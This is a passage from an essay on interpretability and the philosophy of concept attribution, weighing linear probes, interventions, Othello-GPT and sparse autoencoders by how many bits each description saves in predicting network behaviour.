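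Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*, distinguish weak from strong decodability for linear probes. A property is weakly decodable if a probe can read it from new activations of the same kind as its training data. It is strongly decodable if the same probe, without retraining, still reads the property correctly after researchers change the inputs that determine it. Suppose a robot is told to "pick up the red mug", and a probe reads the height of the object it should pick up. If every training instruction concerned the red mug, the probe may have learned to track the mug's height regardless of the instruction. Changing the instruction to "pick up the blue bowl" would reveal this, because the probe would still give the height of the mug.

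Bhardwaj and colleagues ran such a test on π0.5, a network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. They probed for task progress, defined as the fraction of the task's time remaining, which falls from 1 to 0. On ordinary recordings, a linear probe accounted for 95% of the variation in this fraction. Then they kept the images and changed the instruction, for example from "put the pear onto the plate" to "put the apple onto the plate". The robot in the recording was making no progress on the new task, but the probe's output hardly changed. The probe had probably relied on the images alone.

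Bhardwaj and colleagues trained another probe on a deeper layer and included changed instructions in its training data, labeled as no progress. This probe reacted to the changes, but it accounted for only 33% of the variation on ordinary recordings. They count this as strong decodability. The evidence is weaker than that, because the training data already contained swapped nouns. The probe could have learned to detect that the instruction doesn't match the scene, without measuring progress on the new task.

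A fair test of PLURAL would make two changes to "The keys to the cabinet". Replacing "keys" with "key" should reverse the probe's output, and replacing "cabinet" with "cabinets" should leave it unchanged. The same should hold for nouns like "children" that were not in the probe's training data.

Smith and colleagues recommend counterfactual tests for a similar reason. A dog may whine at the door as if it needed the toilet, then play in the garden. Perhaps it wants its owner to falsely believe it needs the toilet, or perhaps it has only learned that whining opens the door. Both explanations fit what the dog has done so far. If it keeps whining at an owner who is plainly skeptical, that favors the second, simpler explanation.

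Raphaël Millière, in his commentary on Futrell and Mahowald, goes further and wants a proposed algorithm to predict what a model will do with inputs unlike its training data and under untried interventions. This requirement, together with a limit on how complicated the mapping between network and algorithm may be, is meant to prevent any network from being matched to any algorithm.

### Does "not" break a truth probe?

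Researchers looking for a concept of truth in language models have tested generalization especially hard. Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, trained small classifiers on language models' activations for true and false statements about topics such as cities, animals and companies. On a topic left out of their training data, the classifiers were right 71–83% of the time on average, depending on the model.

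Levinstein and Herrmann (2024), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, tested the same method on negated statements, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", and the classifiers failed to generalize. A method that needs no labels also failed. It looks for a property that a statement and its negation can't share. Levinstein and Herrmann argued that truth isn't the only such property. If most people believe a statement, they usually disbelieve its negation, so a probe could track common opinion instead of truth.

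Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, found a likely reason for the trouble with negation. Let *t* be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let *p* be 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. Apart from differences between topics, the activations are then roughly

*a* = *t*G + *tp*P,

where G and P are two directions. Truth always moves the activations the same way along G, but negation reverses its effect along P.

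In affirmative statements *p* is always 1, so true and false ones differ along G + P, and a probe trained on them will tend to learn that direction. If G and P are at right angles, the probe's score is

*t*(|G|² + *p*|P|²).

For a negated statement, the score becomes *t*(|G|² − |P|²). If G and P are equally long, the score is zero and the probe does no better than chance. If P is longer, the probe labels true negated statements false and false ones true. A probe trained on both affirmative and negated statements can pick out G alone, and its score is then *t*|G|² for both kinds.

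Bürger and colleagues found this structure in four models, including Gemma-7B and LLaMA3-8B. Their classifier distinguished true from false statements with 94% accuracy. On affirmative statements alone, G + P would save at least as many bits as G, so Dennett's criterion gives no reason to prefer G until someone tests negated statements.

Later results on changes of topic and format are mixed. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad et al., 2024) found that probes trained to detect a model's own errors didn't transfer well between data sets. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (Bao et al., 2025) found consistent truth directions only in some models, and more clearly in the more capable ones. Where such directions existed, probes trained on simple statements also worked on logical combinations and on question answering. So for the more capable models, there is good evidence of a pattern that covers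 short factual statements on many topics. Testing whether that pattern matches TRUE or COMMONLY BELIEVED would require statements that are one but not the other, such as popular misconceptions that the model itself gets right.

### Reciting and using a definition

Passing one kind of test of a concept may predict little about whether a model will pass another. In an example from *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Weeks and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, then filled a gap in a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then correctly said that the word didn't rhyme.

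Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. When a model had defined a concept correctly, it was asked to recognize examples, produce examples and edit texts so that they did or didn't fit the concept. The average failure scores were 0.55 for recognizing examples and 0.40 for each of the other two tasks. The recognition task used yes-or-no questions, and a score of 1 corresponds to guessing, so 0.55 means the models got about 28% of the answers wrong.

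Knowing that a model can define a concept helps only a little in predicting how it will classify examples. At a 28% error rate, the best code saves about 15 bits per hundred answers, compared with the 71 or so it would save at 5%.

Mancoridis and colleagues argue that exams for people work because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. A student who defines a rhyme scheme correctly can usually complete a rhyme, so an examiner needs only a few questions. This argument may be too generous to students, many of whom can recite definitions they can't apply, but it explains why a definition is better evidence of a concept in a person than in a model. The tested models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones, but the test is easy to repeat.

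### Orbits without gravity

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, on simulated planetary orbits. Its predictions of the planets' next positions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in orbits that weren't in its training data.

In Newton's theory, a force proportional to *m*₁*m*₂/*r*² produces these orbits, where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses of the planet and its sun and *r* is the distance between them. Vafa and colleagues trained the network a little further to output this force instead of the next position. They then used a program to search for a formula that fitted the network's answers. The formulas it found were nonsense, with sines inside sines, and differed from one sample of solar systems to the next. The same procedure recovered Newton's law when they applied it to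 a simple predictor that had the true masses and positions.

The network might contain Newton's law in some form that a little further training doesn't bring out, but a follower of Dennett has no use for a law that doesn't help predict what the network does. The network's success with orbits is still a real pattern. Kepler summed up the planets' motions in three laws decades before Newton explained them, and Ladyman uses Kepler's laws as an example of how science compresses data. We can predict how the network will continue a planet's path by attributing ORBIT to it, but attributing GRAVITATIONAL FORCE leads to false predictions as soon as the task changes.

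### How much breadth is fair to demand?

People also make mistakes with concepts they clearly have. Futrell and Mahowald report that people choose the right verb form only 85% of the time in agreement tests like those researchers give to language models. English speakers disagree about whether "the committee are" is correct, so a model that varies between "is" and "are" there isn't making a mistake.

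Scientific laws are limited too. Ladyman gives the example of Boyle's law, according to which the pressure of a gas is inversely proportional to its volume at a fixed temperature. The law holds only approximately, and only when the volume changes slowly. It doesn't apply at all to a few particles in a huge space, because they aren't a gas. According to Ladyman, none of the most predictively successful theories so far is true in all domains and at all scales. So someone who denies that a model has PLURAL because it fails in some cases is applying a standard that physics can't meet either.

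Ladyman expects real things to show up in more than one kind of data. He considers the Game of Life a misleading example partly because gliders appear only in the grid, whereas temperature shows up in many ways. For PLURAL, this would mean testing other words that depend on number as well as verbs, and examining the activations. By this standard, a model that passes modest tests of several kinds has a better claim to the concept than one that is nearly perfect with "is" and "are" but fails with everything else.

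Whether a narrow pattern shows a narrower concept or none depends on whether one can state its limits briefly. Suppose a model makes its verbs agree with fifty arbitrary nouns out of the hundred and uses "is" after all the others. The rule "are if the subject is plural and listed, otherwise is" takes 424 bits. Marking the listed nouns takes 100 more, and exceptions at the old rate take 286. The total of 810 bits is still less than the 1,000 bits of the record, so the data contain a pattern. But the description doesn't cover a hundred-and-first noun, so there is no reason to call the pattern a concept of number.

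If the model instead handled every regular noun but failed on "children" and "mice", we could state the limit in a few words, and it would cover nouns that nobody has tried. The model could have the concept PLURAL with a gap, or it could have only ENDS IN S. Testing it on "The bus by the gate" would distinguish the two, because a model with a gap in its concept PLURAL should still choose "is".

The rhyme schemes are a harder case. A model with a narrower or different concept of ABAB should at least apply it consistently, but GPT-4o rejected its own rhyme. Mancoridis and colleagues found similar contradictions when they asked models to judge their own examples. One can still say that such a model is able to define ABAB, which predicts its definitions well. To say that it has a concept that also covers its poems, one would need a short description of when it gets the rhyme right.

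## How much must the attribution help to predict what the network does?

An attribution's predictive gain is the number of bits it saves in predicting the network's behavior, minus the number of bits needed to state it. The gain can be negative even if the attribution holds in every new case. A plain list of what the network did would then be shorter.

### When PLURAL pays for itself

Suppose half the subjects in a set of sentences are plural, and we want to predict whether a model will prefer "is" or "are". Someone who can only guess needs one bit per sentence to record the model's choices. If the model's verb agrees with the subject 95% of the time, someone who attributes PLURAL to the model needs only H(0.05) ≈ 0.29 bits per sentence, to record the exceptions, and saves about 0.71.

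The rule about plurals took only 336 bits earlier because it relied on a receiver who knows English. Any other receiver also needs a reading rule, which explains how to find the subject of a sentence and how to tell whether it is plural. Suppose the attribution and its reading rule take 5,000 bits together. Over *n* sentences,

payoff = *n* × (1 − H(0.05)) − 5,000,

which turns positive after about 7,000 sentences.

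The figure is only the amount of predicting we have to do before the explanation saves as much information as it takes to state. The model itself doesn't change at that point, and we can reach it sooner by predicting more kinds of behavior. The same reading rule also helps to predict whether the model will write "this" or "these", and whether it will refer back with "it" or "they". If such choices come up ten times on an average page, and the model is equally reliable in all of them, PLURAL reaches that point after 700 pages.

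So far, we have compared PLURAL only with guessing. A simpler rule would predict the verb from the nearest noun. Suppose this rule takes 2,000 bits to explain, since the receiver doesn't need to find the subject. It fails when an attractor differs in number from the subject, as "cabinet" does in "the keys to the cabinet". If the model follows the subject 95% of the time with or without an attractor, how PLURAL compares with the nearest-noun rule depends on how common such attractors are.

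| Openings with an attractor of the other number | Bits per sentence, nearest-noun rule | Bits per sentence, PLURAL | Sentences before PLURAL is the shortest description |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.32 | 0.29 | 81,000 |
| 10% | 0.58 | 0.29 | 10,000 |
| 50% | 1.00 | 0.29 | 7,000 |

When half the openings contain attractors, the nearest-noun rule is no better than guessing. When only 1% do, it is nearly as good as PLURAL, and PLURAL needs far more predictions to make up for its extra 3,000 bits, even though the model is the same. A researcher can favor PLURAL or its rival by choosing how many sentences have attractors, so a claim about how much an attribution helps prediction means little unless the sentences and the rival rule are specified.

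### Concepts that do no work

A network may not use a property that a probe can read from its activations. Wang and colleagues describe amnesic probing, a test for this by Elazar and colleagues. The experimenter trains a linear probe to find the direction for a property, removes that direction from the activations, and measures how much worse the network performs.

In the two-number example from the start, the sentence with activations (2, 1) scored 2 on the weights (0.6, 0.8). Subtracting the score times the weights once, instead of twice as for the mirror image, gives (0.8, −0.6). This scores zero, so the probe can no longer classify the sentence. If the model still chooses its verbs as well as before, it wasn't relying on that direction.

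If removing a direction doesn't lower a model's performance, the model could still be relying on other directions that carry the same information, which is why Hao and Linzen looked for eight of them in BERT. A drop in performance is ambiguous too, since removing any direction might damage something unrelated, so researchers compare the drop with the effect of removing random directions.

Palit and colleagues ran a finer check on Gemma-2-2B by tracing, for each prompt, which features a probe's score depended on and which the next token depended on. Removing the features that mattered only to a probe for toxic language cut its score from 102.5 to 41.3 and never changed the next token. Removing the features that mattered only to the next token changed that token every time and left the probe's score at 101.8. In their example, a sentence quotes an abusive message and continues "The platform...".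 The model can follow this with "removed" whether or not its activations also mark the quotation as toxic.

The first result is less surprising than it looks, because Palit and colleagues selected those features for having no part in producing the next token. The features that mattered to both the probe and the next token are better evidence. Removing them cut the probe's score to 36.5 and changed the next token in 38% of prompts. For a truthfulness probe, the next token changed in 67% of prompts. So the network used some of its information about toxicity to choose the next token, and the rest may matter for later tokens.

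Readability and use can also diverge during training. In the Pythia models that Wang and colleagues studied, the probes' scores mostly kept rising. But for parts of speech in pythia-1b, the prediction error was most sensitive to the probe's directions early on, between roughly the 64th and the 1,000th training step. That sensitivity then declined, though it never fell to the level for nonsense labels. A high probe score at the end of training is therefore a poor guide to how much the network's predictions depend on the concept at that point.

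### Barometers and free lunches

A property the network doesn't use can still predict the output if it tends to occur together with something the network does use. A falling barometer likewise predicts a storm without causing it. This is a problem for Dennett's remark, in the footnote about the "Free Lunch" sign, that whoever finds a predictive pattern of that kind has "ipso facto discovered a causal power".

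Dennett meant patterns that exist because natural selection or some similar process favors good design, so he wasn't claiming that every correlation is a cause. He also described a causal power as a difference that we can test by changing one thing and watching another. For example, changing the words on the restaurant's sign changes the crowd, but pushing down a barometer's needle doesn't bring a storm. The claim is defensible if the pattern has to pass such a test, but otherwise "ipso facto" is too strong.

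*ICON decomposition* (Rane, Simnacher and colleagues, 2026) shows how the mistake arises with networks. The researchers trained an image classifier on photographs of skin, none of which contained the outline of a microscope lens. They then added the outline to varying shares of the melanomas in the test photographs. As the correlation between lens and melanoma rose from 0.30 to 0.94, a linear probe assigned the lens more importance, up to 12% of the total over 18 concepts. The classifier couldn't have learned to rely on the lens, because it was absent from the training photographs. Its activations separated melanomas from other marks, which in these test photographs was almost the same as separating pictures with a lens from pictures without one.

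Rane and colleagues avoid the error by measuring how much of the variation in the activations a concept explains beyond what the other concepts and the diagnosis explain. By this measure, the lens accounted for less than 1% of the variation in the last two layers.

In the photographs where lens and melanoma nearly always went together, "the classifier relies on the lens" would predict many diagnoses and save bits overall. It would probably fail once someone added a lens to a picture of a harmless mole. Adding a lens or removing a direction produces a new case, so Ladyman's requirement of projectibility already covers interventions. A pattern that still saves bits when experimenters change its elements one at a time is as good a candidate for a cause as an experiment can find.

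### From steering to swapping

The simplest intervention is steering, which means adding a multiple of a direction to the activations while the network runs, as Anthropic did when it boosted the Golden Gate Bridge feature. Steering shows that a direction can influence the output, but a large push may take the activations far outside their normal range, and the prediction being tested is often vague, for example that the model will mention the bridge more often.

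An interchange intervention uses only values the network itself produces. Researchers run the model on "The key to the cabinet" and on "The children by the gate". They copy the position along the number direction from the second run into the first, and let the first run finish. If the direction carries PLURAL, the model should now prefer "are" after "The key to the cabinet". If it carries ENDS IN S, the model should still prefer "is", since neither "key" nor "children" ends in *s*. Under either hypothesis, swapping between two openings with regular plural subjects should change nothing.

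Causal abstraction is a general account of what such swaps can establish. It starts from a simple algorithm, such as this one:

1. Set N to the number of the subject.
2. Output "are" if N is plural, and otherwise "is".

The researchers then specify which part of the activations is supposed to correspond to N. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network, over a given set of inputs, if swapping that part of the activations between any two runs has the same effect on the output as swapping N between two runs of the algorithm. Networks rarely match perfectly, so researchers report the percentage of swaps whose effect the algorithm predicts correctly. A high percentage is informative only if there are limits on how activations can be mapped to N, since an unrestricted mapping can match any network to any algorithm.

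Swaps also make it easier for the description to save more bits than it takes up. A thousand openings yield 999,000 ordered pairs, each with an outcome to predict. If the predictions are right 85% of the time, they save 0.39 bits per swap over guessing. The description now has to include the direction, which took 32,768 bits for pythia-1b, as well as the 5,000 bits for the attribution. The savings match this total of 37,768 bits after about 97,000 swaps, which 312 openings are enough to supply. Each opening takes part in hundreds of these swaps, so they aren't independent pieces of evidence. But they are all things the network does, so a description of what it does has to cover them.

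### A network that plays Othello

Researchers have compared rival descriptions most thoroughly for Othello-GPT. Linear probes could read this network's activations as "mine" and "the opponent's" but not as "white" and "black". In Othello, two players take turns placing stones on an eight-by-eight board that starts with four stones in the center. Each new stone must trap one or more of the opponent's stones in a straight line between it and another of the player's own, and the trapped stones change color.

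For *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer network on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. The input was only a sequence of squares, with one token for each of the 60 squares a player can move to, and no board, colors or rules. In new games, the move with the highest probability was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained copy. To check for memorization, Li and colleagues chose one of the four possible opening moves and trained another copy without any games that began with it. The error rate was still only 0.02%.

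Suppose we attribute to the network the concept BOARD, meaning that it keeps track of which squares hold whose stones. In a position with 30 empty squares, 10 of them legal moves, predicting the network's top move takes log₂ 30 ≈ 4.9 bits if we know only which squares are empty. If we also know which moves are legal, it takes log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits, which saves 1.6 bits. A program that works out the legal moves from the game so far might take a thousand characters, or 8,000 bits. If that position is typical, the total saving exceeds the length of the program in fewer than a hundred games.

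The network might play legally without anything like a board inside, so Li and colleagues trained probes to read the state of each square from its activations. Probes with one hidden layer got as few as 1.7% of the squares wrong, compared with about 26% on an untrained network. To edit the board, they chose a square, adjusted the activations step by step until the probe's output for that square changed to a different state, and let the network finish its computation. If the edited board allowed, say, eight legal moves, they took the network's eight most probable moves and counted the illegal moves among them plus the legal moves missing.

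| Edit | Errors per position if the edit had no effect | Errors after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, boards that can occur in a game | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Li and colleagues, boards that can't occur in a game | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| Nanda and colleagues, changing a stone's owner | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Nanda and colleagues, erasing a stone | 2.73 | 0.02 |

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) made the later edits in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*. They added a linear probe's direction for MINE, YOURS or EMPTY to the activations instead of adjusting them step by step. They also found a direction for stones that have just changed color. Subtracting it for one such stone worked less well, leaving 0.49 errors per position, compared with 1.69 without the edit.

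The boards that can't occur in a game are the strongest evidence for BOARD, since the network can't have seen anything like them in training. Someone who thinks the network has only learned which moves tend to follow which has no reason to expect any particular change from the edit, and would make about 2.6 errors per position, compared with almost none for someone who attributes BOARD to it.

### Hundreds of small rules

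The network may not update its board the way a programmer would. Nanda and colleagues noticed that from about the middle of the game, the network often had the legal moves right in an earlier layer than it had the whole board right, and increasingly often as the game went on. They suggested that a shortcut may be enough late in the game, when most of the remaining empty squares are likely to be legal. But the network still used the board at that stage. When they edited the board late in the game, the error was still only 0.11 per position.

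One such shortcut is a unit in an early layer that responds when a player has just moved to A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied. It shifts the activations towards representing B4, C4 and D4 as that player's. This is only a good guess, because B4 and C4 change color only if they held the opponent's stones and D4 held one of the player's own. Many such guesses, correcting one another from layer to layer, could produce the right board nearly every time without any general procedure for flipping stones.

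In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) tried to describe the later units with rules of this kind. For each unit they fitted a decision tree, which predicts the unit's activation from the answers to up to four yes-or-no questions in a row, such as whether the opponent holds E2. For 913 of the 2,048 units in one late layer, the tree accounted for more than 70% of the variation in activation. The network's accuracy stayed high when they replaced such units with the trees, but fell sharply when they removed the units.

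They also used the trees to find the units that should mark a given square as playable along a given line, and switched those units off. For the 48 squares outside the middle of the board, the square's probability fell below 1% of its previous value in 7.7% of the positions where the move was legal along that line, compared with 0.8% of the positions where a different line made it legal. The trees therefore identify the right units, but in most positions other parts of the network compensated, and Singh and colleagues accept that they are missing some of the mechanisms.

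A tree four questions deep has at most 15 questions, each chosen from 320 possible ones, and 16 answers. At 8 bits per answer, it takes about 250 bits to describe. The trees for all 913 units take about 230,000 bits, nearly thirty times as many as the program for legal moves. BOARD plus the rules of Othello is therefore a much shorter description for predicting moves. The trees are worth their extra length only if we also want to predict what individual units do or what happens when someone switches them off, which BOARD does not predict.

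The local rules also depend on BOARD, because the trees test who holds which square. To apply a rule stated only in terms of past moves, one would first have to work out from the whole game who holds E2. Singh and colleagues got similar results when they gave the trees the board read from the network's own activations. So the evidence for local rules counts against a single procedure for updating and using the board, but not against BOARD itself. Similarly, in Dennett's second set of frames, repeated majority votes sharpened blurry stripes into bars without any rule for drawing bars.

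### Newer tests and a weaker network

Later work has mostly made the rivals stronger. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares the probes with a board on which no stone ever changes color, which anyone can work out from the list of moves without understanding captures. A linear probe for "mine", "theirs" and "empty" had an accuracy of 0.99, which closed 92% of the gap between this rival and a perfect score. The rival must therefore get more than 80% of the squares right, so the probe's lead over it is much smaller than its lead over chance.

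In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models, from GPT-2 to Qwen2.5, on Othello. They report matching the models' internal features to the board with up to 99% accuracy, without labeled examples, and finding similar features across models. These results make it less likely that BOARD is a quirk of one network.

Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, found that the total probability Othello-GPT gives to illegal moves rises during the game, reaching 7.1% at the 58th move. BOARD therefore predicts the network's behavior less well at the end of the game, where Nanda and colleagues found signs of shortcuts. The shortcuts could explain the errors, but nobody has yet shown that they do. Cao and colleagues also used how far the activations jumped from one move to the next to tell illegal moves from legal ones, and this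 method ranked an illegal move above a legal one about 68% of the time. They didn't test whether changing the activations makes the network break the rules.

A copy trained on human games does much worse. Li and colleagues trained it on about 112,000 championship games, and its top move was illegal 5.17% of the time. Their best probes got about 9% of its squares wrong, far fewer than for an untrained network. According to Cao and colleagues, however, Vafa and colleagues found that such a network predicts a move after one sequence of moves but rejects it after another that leads to the same board. When they replaced a small fraction of its moves with other legal ones, most of the resulting games were invalid. BOARD helps to predict what this network does in ordinary championship games, but it gives false predictions in the cases where keeping track of a board would matter most.

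Changing the rules would be an even harder test. *MetaOthello* (2026) introduces variants of the game, including one in which only the two outermost trapped stones change color, and one that keeps Othello's rules but uses different tokens for the squares. A network trained on Othello and the relabeled game could use one internal board for both. If it had only local rules tied to particular tokens, it would need a second set, and describing both sets would take about twice as many bits as describing one.

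### How much is enough?

Dennett's criterion for a pattern in a given set of data is that it saves some bits, but this is too weak a test for attributing concepts. The skin classifier would count as relying on a lens it had never seen, as long as lens and melanoma went together in the photographs. We can rule out most such cases by requiring that the attribution also save bits when predicting the results of interventions.

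An attribution shouldn't have to give a shorter description than every rival, because a network would then lose its concepts once someone had recorded enough of its behavior. Othello-GPT has about 25 million weights, which take 400 million bits at 16 bits each, and they predict its top move exactly. BOARD leaves about 3.3 bits per position unpredicted. After some two million games, the weights would be a shorter description than BOARD plus the bits needed to correct it, and Othello-GPT's training data contained ten times that many games.

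The remaining option is to require that the attribution help enough for a stated purpose. Someone who wants to know which moves Othello-GPT will consider legal can use BOARD and the rules of the game. An engineer who wants to stop it from recognizing one diagonal needs the trees. Someone who can't tolerate an illegal move near the end of the game needs something more accurate than BOARD. The purpose determines which cases and rivals count and how many errors are acceptable. It doesn't change how many bits an attribution saves on those cases, just as Jones's preference for quick bets didn't change how often his rule was right.

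Some requirements for attributing a concept make sense for almost any purpose, which partly answers the objection that whether a network has a concept shouldn't depend on what anyone wants to predict. The attribution should improve predictions on new cases, including interventions, and it should do better than the simpler alternatives people would otherwise use, such as checking whether the nearest noun is plural or tracking the board without captures. Othello-GPT trained on random games meets these requirements for BOARD by a wide margin, but the copy trained on human games doesn't. The evidence for PLURAL in pythia-1b is good but narrower. Yao and colleagues traced the route from the subject to the verb, but they tested little beyond "is" and "are".

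## What if two descriptions of the network's concepts predict equally well?

Two attributions can contradict each other even when both save bits on new cases and interventions and both beat the simpler alternatives. Dennett's mild realism about beliefs differed from Davidson's view over this possibility.

### Brown, Jones and Ella

When Jones and Brown bet on dots, Brown's rule is more accurate and Jones's is easier to use. Dennett also imagines them betting on what a woman named Ella will do. Their accounts of what she believes and wants agree in outline but differ in details, and Brown predicts that she will kill herself while Jones predicts that she won't.

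Suppose Brown and Jones have each made 1,000 yes-or-no predictions about Ella. Both were right 850 times, both were wrong 50 times, and each was right 50 times when the other was wrong. Each was therefore right 900 times, and listing the exceptions to either account takes about 469 bits. If Ella does kill herself, Brown wins that bet. But Jones can treat it as one more miss, just as Brown does when he is wrong about whether Ella will order the steak or the lobster.

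Dennett didn't think such excuses were always available. An account of Ella is wrong if its defender has to claim that she mistook the bullets for foil-wrapped chocolates. He also granted that a close look at Ella's last moments would favor Brown's account. But this would mean leaving the intentional stance for a slower method, and both interpreters had accepted some false predictions to avoid using one.

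The idea comes from the philosopher W. V. Quine, who argued that translation is indeterminate. Two translators of an unknown language could write manuals that both fit everything its speakers say and do but disagree about particular sentences, with no fact to decide between them. Davidson accepted this but thought it harmless, which is why he made the comparison with Fahrenheit and Celsius. Dennett thought the comparison failed. Anyone can convert 32°F to 0°C, so people using the two scales never make different bets because of them, but people using the two accounts of Ella do. He concluded that there could be "two different, but equally real, patterns" in what she does, and no deeper fact to decide between them.

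His conclusion holds only if no pattern in the wins and losses would let either man improve his account. Suppose a model completes 1,000 openings. In 950 of them the subject is an ordinary noun, and the model always gets the verb right. Another 25 have subjects like "the committee", and the last 25 are about a single pair of scissors or trousers. The model prefers "are" in all 50. A researcher who attributes PLURAL to the model counts the committee openings as mistakes, and one who attributes MORE THAN ONE counts the scissors and trousers openings. Each researcher needs about 169 bits to specify the exceptions.

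Dennett mentions a similar case in a footnote. Two people agree on everything a machine will do but disagree about which of its actions are errors, because they take it for different Turing machines. He thought the question of which machine it really is had no answer. But the tie over committees and scissors is easy to break. The rule "are if the subject is plural or several, otherwise is" takes 88 more bits than the rule about plurals and has no exceptions, so it saves 81 bits overall. A tie can last only if no short rule separates the disputed cases.

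Even then, someone who consults both Brown and Jones can predict better than either. When the two agree, they are right 94% of the time, so using both accounts reduces the 469 bits to about 379. But when they disagree, this person can only offer even odds, so the better record wouldn't show whether Ella was suicidal.

### Same activations, different features

Researchers who use sparse autoencoders also have to choose between descriptions. Training starts from random weights, and a number called the seed determines which ones. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders that differed only in the seed. They then paired the features of two autoencoders so that the directions in each pair were as similar as possible overall.

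Each feature has one direction for detecting it in the activations and another for writing it back. Paulo and Belrose counted a feature as shared only if both directions matched it to the same feature in the other autoencoder with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means directions at right angles. Two autoencoders with about 32,000 features for a small model, Pythia-160M, shared 42% of them. Two with about 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B shared 30%. When they compared nine autoencoders for Pythia-160M, about 35% of the features in any one of them appeared in none of the others.

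Some of the features that didn't recur were easy to interpret. One autoencoder had a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its explanation scored 0.865 out of 1 when tested on new text. The nearest feature in another autoencoder responded to odd characters inside longer words. The overlap between autoencoders' features was greater with an older type of autoencoder and with longer training, but it fell as the number of features grew.

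*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) found more agreement with a looser comparison, which used only the directions for writing features back. The study trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2, each with 16,384 features. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other autoencoders, but most features reappeared either in nearly all of them or in almost none. Removing many of the features that rarely reappeared changed the model's next-token error only modestly, while removing far fewer stable ones increased it considerably more.

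The unstable features fell in roughly the same region of the activation space in every run, so they were not just noise. Suppose two features describe points in a plane. The point (3, 1) is 3 steps east and 1 step north, but it is also about 2.8 steps northeast and 1.4 steps southeast. Both pairs of directions describe every point exactly. If most points lie due east or due north, the first pair is better, because it usually needs only one direction per point. If the points are spread evenly, neither pair is better, and which one the autoencoder learns can depend on the seed.

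The features an autoencoder finds also depend on how much data it is trained on. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared autoencoders trained on 5 to 50 million tokens with one trained on 500 million. The smaller runs preserved the language model's predictions almost as well. But for one type of autoencoder on Gemma-2-2B, after 5 million tokens only 2% of features strictly matched those of the largest run, and after 50 million only 29% did.

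### Blue squares and Einstein

Changing the size of the dictionary changes the features. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) compared dictionaries for GPT-2 with between 768 and 98,304 features. Some features in a larger dictionary were new, such as one for the phrase "make sure". Others were finer versions of a feature in a smaller dictionary. In an example from earlier work, a feature for base64 text splits into separate features for letters, digits and encoded ordinary text.

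Features can also merge. Leask and colleagues imagine a network that represents three colors and three shapes. A small dictionary might have six features and describe a blue square with "blue" and "square". A larger one might have nine features, one for each combination, such as "blue square". Autoencoder training penalizes the number of active features, which favors the larger dictionary.

Description length, however, favors a description with six features, three colors and three shapes, over a description with nine, one for each combination. If all nine combinations are equally common, naming a color and then a shape takes log₂ 3 + log₂ 3 ≈ 3.2 bits, the same as naming one of the nine combinations. But the nine-feature description has to specify three more directions, and it can't describe a combination that was missing from its training data.

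Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the directions found by the first, to look for merged features in GPT-2. It broke a feature for Albert Einstein into parts including scientists, famous people and Germany. The parts it found across all features accounted for only 55% of the variation in the original directions, so the first autoencoder's features weren't just combinations of them. Leask and colleagues concluded that no single size of autoencoder gives a complete list of indivisible features.

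### Thousands of explanations for four answers

Rival descriptions can also disagree about the steps of a computation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network to compute "exclusive or", which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network could, for example, check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1, or check separately for each of the two acceptable combinations. The network had only two hidden layers of three units, so the researchers could test every part of it.

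Researchers found 85 subnetworks that gave all the right answers on their own. The units of each subnetwork could stand for logical steps in about 536 ways on average, making 45,543 interpretations in all. The researchers also searched for units that responded to interchange interventions exactly as the variables in each of two algorithms would. They found 159 perfect matches, with some for each algorithm.

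Listing the network's four answers takes four bits, while picking out one of 45,543 interpretations takes more than fifteen. So no interpretation could save bits overall by predicting the answers alone. It would also have to help predict the activations or the effects of interventions. The 159 matches do predict the effects of interventions, but those that involve different units predict the results of different swaps, so several can be correct at once.

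Méloux and colleagues found fewer interpretations when they trained networks on more logical operations at once, up to four. They found more in larger networks, with the median rising from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two units to five. These are toy networks, but they argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in large models has to show why. They also found that choosing the simplest explanation still left more than one.

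### What identical predictions guarantee

Some theorems limit how different two models can be if they make the same predictions. Write *f*(*x*) for a language model's last-layer activations for the text *x*, and *g*(*y*) for the stored list it compares them with to score the token *y*. Multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results gives that score, *f*(*x*) · *g*(*y*). For any two tokens,

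log [*p*(*y* | *x*) / *p*(*y*₀ | *x*)] = *f*(*x*) · (*g*(*y*) − *g*(*y*₀)),

where *p*(*y* | *x*) is the probability that *y* comes next and *y*₀ is a token chosen for comparison.

Suppose two models give every token the same probability after every text. The left side of the equation is then the same for both. If each model has 512 activations per token, 512 suitably different tokens give 512 equations, which are enough to work out *f*(*x*). The same equations hold for the other model, so a single matrix M converts one model's activations into the other's for every text:

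*f*₁(*x*) = M *f*₂(*x*).
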